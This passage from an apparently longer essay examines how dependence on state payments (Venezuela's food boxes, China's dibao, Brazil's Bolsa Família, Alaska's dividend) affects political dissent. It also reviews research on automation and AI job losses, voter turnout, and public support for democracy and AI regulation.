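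State employees might have liked the government more to begin with. *The Autocratic Middle Class* (Barnes, 2024), a review of Rosenfeld's book of the same name, describes two checks on this. Russian students planning a career in the state supported democracy as much as those planning to work in the private sector. In a Ukrainian survey of the same people in 2003, 2004 and 2007, middle-class respondents' support for democracy fell after they joined the state sector, not before.

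State jobs may therefore change what people want as well as what they dare to do. Rosenfeld (2020), in *State Dependency and the Limits of Middle Class Support for Democracy*, found a similar pattern in employment histories from 27 post-communist countries. Under authoritarian rule, careers in the state sector reduced support for democracy, especially among middle-class professionals. But some of these people may only have learned to answer surveys cautiously.

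The two groups also don't always differ much. The Conversation (2019) reported that 68% of state workers and 69% of private-sector workers in Russia's middle class wanted the state to have more power over the economy and politics. Trust in the president differed somewhat more, at 73% and 64%. In *The Political Values of the State and Private Sectors*, Mareeva and Ross found that most of the Russian middle class supported the regime. These findings are about general values, while the clearest evidence from Moscow is about protest. A private employer can also dismiss a protester, particularly if the firm needs government contracts, so private work makes people independent of the state only if their employer is independent of it too.

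### Food boxes in Venezuela

In Venezuela the government became both the main employer and a major supplier of food. Fakhri (2025), the United Nations expert on the right to food, reports in *Visit to the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* that the economy shrank by about 74% between 2014 and 2022, and that American and other sanctions made the crisis worse. In 2020, according to a UN Human Rights Council report, two-thirds of formal workers were in the public sector, where average pay was between two and five dollars a month.

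Venezuelan families could not live on the minimum wage, so they relied on government payments and on subsidised food packages from local committees known as CLAPs. The human-rights organisation Provea (2024) reports that the minimum wage averaged $3.62 a month in 2023, while a basic basket of food cost $506. A worker who received every bonus and subsidy that Provea lists would have got about $128 a month on top of this. The state handed out some of this money through an identity card called the "homeland card". An article quoted in Caracas Chronicles' *No Food for You… If You Don’t Vote for Us* (2018) says that the card let the government track who had voted, so officials could put pressure on food recipients who were reluctant to vote.

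People didn't necessarily trust that their choice of candidate would stay secret, even if the government knew only who had voted. Before the 2018 presidential election, some Venezuelans feared that the government would find out if they voted against President Nicolás Maduro and stop their food, according to a Reuters story carried by VOA. Seven in ten people had received the food packages, though recipients said they often arrived half full and only every few months.

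Loyalists may be over-represented in food programmes because they are more willing to sign up. To find out whom the government was targeting, *How Clientelism Works* (Rodríguez, 2024) compares changes in food deliveries in the state of Barinas, where the election for governor was unexpectedly repeated in January 2022, with changes in neighbouring Apure, which had no repeat election. Voters in Barinas became more likely to receive packages, and the increase was larger among moderate opposition and third-party voters. The government seems to have spent its extra food on people whose votes it might win, since its loyalists were going to vote for it anyway.

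The opposition still won in Barinas. In the July 2024 presidential election, tally sheets the opposition collected from most polling stations showed that Maduro had lost heavily, but the electoral authority declared him the winner. He remained in power until American forces seized him in January 2026. Many people who depended on the government for food had evidently voted against it, so Maduro also needed fraud and force to stay in office.

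### Payments by right and by favour

A payment is a legal right if a rule settles who gets it and a court will enforce that rule, and discretionary if an official can decide who gets it or when it stops. Venezuela shows why a law is not enough without a court to enforce it. The constitution commits the state to food security, and a 2018 law governs the food committees. But Fakhri says the Supreme Court has reportedly ruled in some cases that social and economic rights fall outside judicial protection. A mother whose food packages stop may therefore have to appeal to the people who stopped them.

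China's minimum-income programme, dibao, is officially for poor households. In *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), the political scientist Jennifer Pan found that local officials also directed it to people they considered likely to cause trouble, such as former prisoners. The payments gave officials a reason to visit these people regularly and watch them. An authoritarian government can use welfare to monitor its likely opponents as well as to reward its supporters. Welfare can also be used to pressure voters in democracies. Rodríguez cites research that found threats to take away voters' existing benefits were common in Hungary's 2014 election.

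Payments made by fixed rules seem to weaken local clientelism. Brazil's Bolsa Família programme, which began in 2003, paid poor families directly, so mayors had little control over the money. Anderson Frey's *Cash Transfers, Clientelism, and Political Enfranchisement* (2019) found that wider coverage made local elections more competitive and reduced sitting mayors' advantage. This agrees with the cistern experiment, although Frey could not assign the payments at random.

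It is less clear whether such payments win votes for the national government that introduces them. In Mexico, the government randomly selected which villages would receive Progresa payments first. Ana De La O (2013) found that these villages gave the ruling party more votes, but Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera (2020) found no effect after correcting errors in the analysis. In Uruguay, Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito (2011) compared households just above and just below the cutoff for a cash programme and found that recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the government. Gatica-Arreola's *The Effect of Social Programs on Voting Decisions* also found that an unconditional payment from a local government in Mexico influenced recipients' votes.

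Voting for a government because it introduced a useful payment is ordinary democratic politics. It becomes a danger to democracy when people think they could lose the payment by voting for the opposition. A strict rule about who qualifies protects individuals from being punished for their vote, but a ruler can still tell everyone that his opponents would abolish the programme.

One of the few experiments under authoritarian rule took place in Uganda. In 2008 the government randomly chose 265 of 535 eligible groups of young people and gave them grants worth nearly $400 per person to start businesses. After four years, the grants had raised earnings by 38%. Christopher Blattman, Mathilde Emeriau and Nathan Fiala (2018) found that recipients were no more likely to support the ruling party, and campaigned and voted slightly more for the opposition. Recipients may not have realised the government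 was behind the grants. Or they may no longer have needed favours because they had a trade and their own tools, and the government could not easily take back money they had already spent on training and equipment.

### Living on payments when AI does the work

If AI did most of the work, most people might live on payments from the state. A guaranteed income could give a whole population the kind of security that cisterns gave a few hundred Brazilian households. The nurse could join the march without worrying that she would be unable to pay her rent if she were fired. The accounts clerk whose job had gone to software would not need to ask a councillor for help. People could also spend more time on politics.

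In the opposite case, everyone would depend on a single payer. A nurse dismissed by a state hospital today can look for work at a private clinic, but she couldn't if machines did the nursing. People would also lose the power to strike. In Venezuela the government needed local committees to distribute food, whereas a computer system could stop one person's income without anyone visiting her street. The ruler wouldn't have to do this often. If he cut off one protester in a hundred and made sure the others heard about it, many would probably stay at home next time.

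The Gulf monarchies give some idea of how this might work, because oil pays for much of what their citizens receive. Kuwaiti citizenship brings access to state jobs, housing support and free health care. In 2014 the government stripped several people of their citizenship, including a former opposition member of parliament and the owner of a critical television station. Kuwaiti law generally prevents courts from reviewing such decisions. A government can therefore provide generous benefits and still hold a powerful threat over its citizens, who have more to lose when the benefits are larger.

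How much an income frees people depends partly on whether anyone can stop it for one person at a time. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from invested oil revenue since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, and the state supreme court later ruled that the dividend depended on the annual budget, so the payment was less secure than many Alaskans had assumed. But Walker had to cut it for his supporters as well as his opponents, and the resulting anger damaged his chances of re-election. A ruler who doesn't face free elections has less to fear from a general cut, but would still risk angering everyone at once.

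Courts also have to act quickly. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers against a protest by truck drivers and their supporters, and banks froze more than 200 accounts without court orders. The banks unfroze most of them within weeks. In January 2024 a federal court ruled that the government had been wrong to use the powers. Someone who lives from one monthly payment to the next can't wait two years for a judgment. A law that continued the payments until a court had heard the case would protect such a person much better than a right to compensation afterwards.

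Owning assets can give people time to resist. Someone with a year's savings can survive a long court case, and income from shares in many companies is harder to cut off than a single payment from the state. But a government that can freeze a benefit can usually freeze a brokerage account. Physical assets such as cisterns or solar panels are harder to disable from a distance, but they rarely make people fully independent. During the Brazilian drought, households with cisterns in the driest municipalities still had about 4,000 litres of water each delivered over the year, compared with 1,750 in the wettest.

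A ruler who benefits from people's dependence has a reason to keep their income at his discretion. He might announce a generous payment but divide it into bonuses that he can change each month, as Venezuela's government did when it let wages collapse. People will find it easiest to demand an enforceable right to an income while they can still strike for it.

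## AI job losses and support for democracy

A payment from the state gives a ruler power over people mainly when they can't earn a living without it. In late 2026 it was still unclear how many people AI would put in that position, but American office work had stopped growing. In November the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the job market, and a group called RAISE US reported that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the actual number at about 31.9 million, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

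Most of the missing workers were people whom employers never hired, not people who had lost a job. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while the share across the broader economy hardly changed. The accounts clerk might therefore keep her job while her firm stops hiring graduates.

### Missing jobs and expected losses

AI may not be the main cause of the shortfall. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the fall in the main white-collar sectors to late 2022. ChatGPT came out only that November, so AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. Output in these sectors kept growing as they shed jobs, which could happen if software were doing more of the work, but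 also if firms were cutting workers they had never needed.

Two other sources give a less gloomy picture of employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the asset manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations using records of what people use AI for. It found no detectable effect on employment up to 2025, but real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations most exposed to AI. Low earners lost the most, and top earners had no significant loss. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they had reduced it. These figures count employers regardless of how many jobs each added or cut, so they don't show whether total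 entry-level hiring rose.

The fear of AI job losses is much better documented than the losses themselves. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., September 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) gives the main figures. In the median country, 46% of people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, 9% expected it to increase them, and 25% weren't sure. South Koreans and Australians were the most pessimistic, at 76%, followed by Americans at 71%, up from 64% in a Pew survey two years earlier. People in poorer countries were generally less worried, and Nigerians were almost evenly divided.

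Economic insecurity includes the fear of losing work, so premise (5), that AI may raise insecurity, already seems true in a weak sense. But the survey asked about jobs in the whole country, and a pensioner can expect AI to destroy millions of jobs without fearing for his own income. None of these figures shows that AI has made people unsure of food or shelter, the more serious kind of insecurity.

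### Robots, the radical right and turnout

Industrial robots are a better guide to how lasting job losses affect politics, because factories began installing them decades ago. *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, 2021) covers voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each person's vulnerability, the researchers estimated which jobs that person would probably have had before robots spread, based on characteristics such as age, sex and education. They combined this with how easily robots could do those jobs and how quickly the person's country was adopting robots. They didn't rely on people's current jobs because a welder who lost his job to a robot may now drive a taxi, and would then look as if robots had never threatened him.

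Anelli and his colleagues found that people who were more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for attitudes such as hostility to immigrants. Mutz found no such effect of recent job loss on Americans' votes in 2016, but Anelli and his colleagues were measuring people's long-term prospects. Their measure may partly reflect other reasons why less educated men vote for these parties, though differences in how fast countries adopted robots help to separate those reasons from the effect of robots. Supporting these parties also doesn't necessarily mean wanting authoritarian rule.

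In the United States, robots seem to have kept some people from voting at all. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, compared changes in turnout across 722 local labour markets from 2000 to 2008 and from 2008 to 2016. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry installed. Local events could distort a simple comparison. For example, a union that weakens may stop getting its members to vote and also stop winning the high wages that make robots worth buying. The researchers therefore used robot adoption in five European countries to isolate the part of American adoption that came from better technology.

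A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots lowered turnout in presidential elections by about one percentage point. Nationally, this meant about a million fewer voters over eight years, or less than 1% of the votes cast in a presidential election. Chinese imports reduced average household income by about as much as robots did, but they did not lower turnout in presidential elections and may have raised it in elections to the House of Representatives. Lost income therefore can't fully explain the drop in turnout.

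Job losses from automation may discourage voting because people see them as inevitable. *When Job Losses Feel Inevitable, Voters Stay Home* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog's summary of the version published in 2026, describes an online experiment in which participants read about layoffs due to either automation or foreign trade. They considered both equally important, but 49.5% thought the layoffs from automation were inevitable, compared with 30.3% for trade. Only 6% thought the federal government could prevent layoffs from automation, compared with 21% for trade. Workers who think nobody could have prevented their layoffs have less reason to vote than workers who can blame the politicians who signed a trade deal.

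The experiment shows that people hold these beliefs, but not that the beliefs kept anyone from voting in the places that lost jobs to robots. Presidential campaigns also spent less on advertising in those places, and the advertisements rarely mentioned technology and were often about trade instead. Chugunova and her colleagues worry that this could become a vicious circle, in which people stop voting because politicians offer them nothing, and politicians then have less reason to offer them anything.

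Robots may also have affected how people voted. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in areas with more robots. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2026), Borwein, Magistro and colleagues cite research showing that populist parties shifted blame for earlier automation onto trade and migration. Some workers may have accepted this explanation and voted for the people who offered it, while others gave up on politics.

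### Why withdrawal is a different danger

People can stop voting without becoming more willing to accept a dictator. They may value free elections as much as ever but think none of the candidates can help them. Their absence can still help an authoritarian politician. Suppose 100 people vote, 53 for a candidate who respects the constitution and 47 for one who doesn't. If ten of the 53 stay home at the next election, the second candidate wins 47 to 43 without persuading anyone. Abstention can also hurt him if his own supporters are the ones who stop voting.

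Withdrawal from voting also calls for a different remedy than support for a strong leader. A voter who wants a strong leader to protect her job might return to a moderate party that also protected it. Someone who has stopped voting may never hear about that party's plan, or may doubt that any plan could work. If most people with no economic leverage also stop voting, a government can neglect them while still holding elections.

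Losing a job can make people more politically active. *Job Loss and Political Entry* (Barros and Schmeißer, 2024) studied Brazilians who lost work in mass layoffs, through no fault of their own, and found that they became more likely to join a political party and run for local office. PsyPost's *Personal crises reduce voter turnout but can spur other political action* describes American research in which people with financial, health or housing troubles voted less but were sometimes more likely to protest or contact officials. Running for office or going to a protest takes far more effort than voting, so lack of time can't be the only reason people stop voting. They may take more political action when they have a specific demand and know whom to take it to.

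### Experiments on fear of AI

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that fear of AI affects people's view of democracy. It first analyses survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most thought AI was replacing more work than it created, and they were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology than people who thought AI created work. These differences remained after controlling for political views, social background and attitudes to technology.

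A survey like this can't show whether fear of AI makes people dissatisfied or dissatisfied people expect the worst of AI. Granulo and colleagues therefore ran experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace human labour, and others that it would create new jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI. Part of the difference may be because reading about new jobs reassured people.

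These effects do not depend on anyone losing a job. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), a university press release, Granulo says that AI's actual impact on the labour market is still limited. The researchers did not study why the gloomy story lowered trust, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. The story may have made people think that politics can't change what happens, as the news about automation did in Chugunova's experiment.

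People who say they are dissatisfied with democracy may want either more democracy or a different system. Someone who wants a more democratic government because she thinks parliament listens only to technology companies will probably say she is dissatisfied, but so may someone who thinks parliaments are a waste of time. Questions about trust have the same problem. Granulo and colleagues measured satisfaction, trust and willingness to take part, none of which shows whether people would accept a leader who cancelled elections.

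### Why AI had not divided voters

Political parties mostly weren't competing to exploit fear of AI, though they presumably would have been if that fear were already pushing people towards extreme politicians. To find out why, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Among those who had read nothing about the subject during the survey, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% said they would sign a petition about it.

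The other participants first read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, attributed to an invented politician. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but it did not make people significantly more willing to sign any petition. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by about three points. Optimists tended to become more concerned about jobs after reading the pessimistic statement, and pessimists tended to become less concerned after reading the optimistic one. When Battiston and colleagues questioned some of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

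A party that wants to stir up its supporters has little reason to raise an isson which speeches make people more moderate. Battiston and colleagues also think politicians are cautious because nobody knows who will gain and who will lose from AI. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, a paper by political scientists, notes that forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable differ widely. This uncertainty makes it hard for politicians to promise to protect the people who will lose.

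The study is good evidence about politics in 2024, but AI can do far more now. A single statement from an unknown politician is also much weaker than a campaign that a party runs for years. Borwein and colleagues argue that AI could become more divisive than earlier automation because it threatens a wider range of workers, including well-paid professionals, and because parties learned from the backlash against trade how useful such anger can be.

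A survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 grouped respondents by what they thought AI would do to the economy. The largest group, 37.5%, thought it would replace workers' skills and enrich companies while making products worse and more expensive. Another 33.5% thought it would make workers better at their jobs, and the rest thought it would make little difference or didn't know. Compared with people who thought AI would help workers, the largest group were more likely to favour taxing AI, regulating it and restricting immigration.

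In the United States, people in this group were more likely than those who thought AI would help workers to have voted for Trump in 2020. In Canada, though, they were more likely to have voted for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with close ties to unions. Fear of AI can't have caused many of these votes, since people cast them before ChatGPT existed. Whatever made people vote this way probably also affects what they think of AI, and leaders in each country could direct the fear in different ways.

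### From lost work to authoritarian rule

Fear of losing a job may have different political effects from actually losing one. Fear is much more common. About seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, while the whole shortfall in white-collar work equals one job in twenty-two. But reading one story about AI may affect people only briefly, as in the follow-up by Battiston and colleagues. Someone who has been out of work for three years can't forget it as easily. She also knows how much help she got, so a government that paid her rent and retrained her might keep her trust even though it failed to protect her job.

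Evidence on robots comes closest to testing the effects of actual job losses, but applying it to AI is an inference. Robots mainly replaced factory workers, whereas AI also threatens accountants, lawyers and programmers. These professionals are on average better educated than factory workers, more likely to vote and more used to dealing with officials, so they may organise instead of withdrawing from politics. They also tend to hold more liberal views, which would make them harder for the radical right to recruit. But they have more status to lose, as did the German shopkeepers who turned to the Nazis during the Depression.

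It is also an inference that dissatisfaction would lead people to accept authoritarian rule, because none of these studies asked people who had lost work to AI whether they would accept a ruler they couldn't vote out. The 32-country experiment gives reason to doubt that AI job losses alone would make people care less about free elections, though people who lost work might give up free elections in exchange for a smaller sum.

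A better test would be to follow the same office workers for several years and repeatedly ask them to choose between societies with and without free elections. Researchers could then compare people who lost their jobs to AI with similar people who kept them. If the first group became more willing to give up elections, that would be strong evidence for the link between premises (4) and (5). Researchers could also ask who received unemployment benefits and for how long. If Roosevelt's version of the argument is right, views should change less among people whom an elected government had helped.

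### Public demand for rules and a share of the gains

People can use democracy to protect jobs they fear losing. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey of 24,493 people in 11 rich democracies, including the United States, Britain, Poland and South Korea. In every country, a majority wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain.

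Sacchi and Buzzelli also asked people how strictly governments should regulate AI at work under different scenarios for jobs and profits. Support for strict rules was highest when a firm cut jobs without increasing its profits, and much lower when AI also created new jobs. Left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules than right-wing ones, but the effect on jobs changed opinions across the political spectrum, and as much among supporters of the radical right as among anyone else. A moderate party that offered to protect jobs might therefore win back some of the voters who left partly because of robots, much as Sweden's Social Democrats gave struggling farmers a reason to support democracy in 1933.

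However, people who want the government to act may still disagree about what it should do. In Borwein's survey, people who expected AI to replace workers preferred to slow AI down, while those who expected it to help workers preferred spending on education and retraining. Companies will also try to influence which policies the government chooses. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* points out that AI has concentrated capital and increased the technology industry's interest in capturing its regulators.

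Governments have so far responded unevenly. Sacchi and Buzzelli note that the European Union has postponed several of its rules for high-risk AI systems and that Trump has rejected new restrictions because he thinks they would help China. But California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and has since asked state officials for new proposals, including a possible "kill switch" for the most advanced models. Most of this debate is about the danger of losing control of AI, and much less is about who will pay for lost jobs.

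Besides providing a guaranteed income, governments could use the gains from AI to create jobs. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, to spend the revenue on jobs in areas such as care and education. Sperling thinks full employment should come before cash payments, partly because workers with several job offers can demand better wages and conditions. These jobs would also preserve some of the leverage people get from being needed. But if the state became the only large employer, its workers could stay away from protests, as the Russian professionals did.

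If people saw any such plan work, it could also make them more willing to vote. Granulo suggests telling people that AI's effect on jobs is not predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it. This might help for a while, but people who have watched several governments do nothing about automation have good reason not to believe it. They would be easier to convince if a government they had elected kept some of them in work or gave them a share of the profits.
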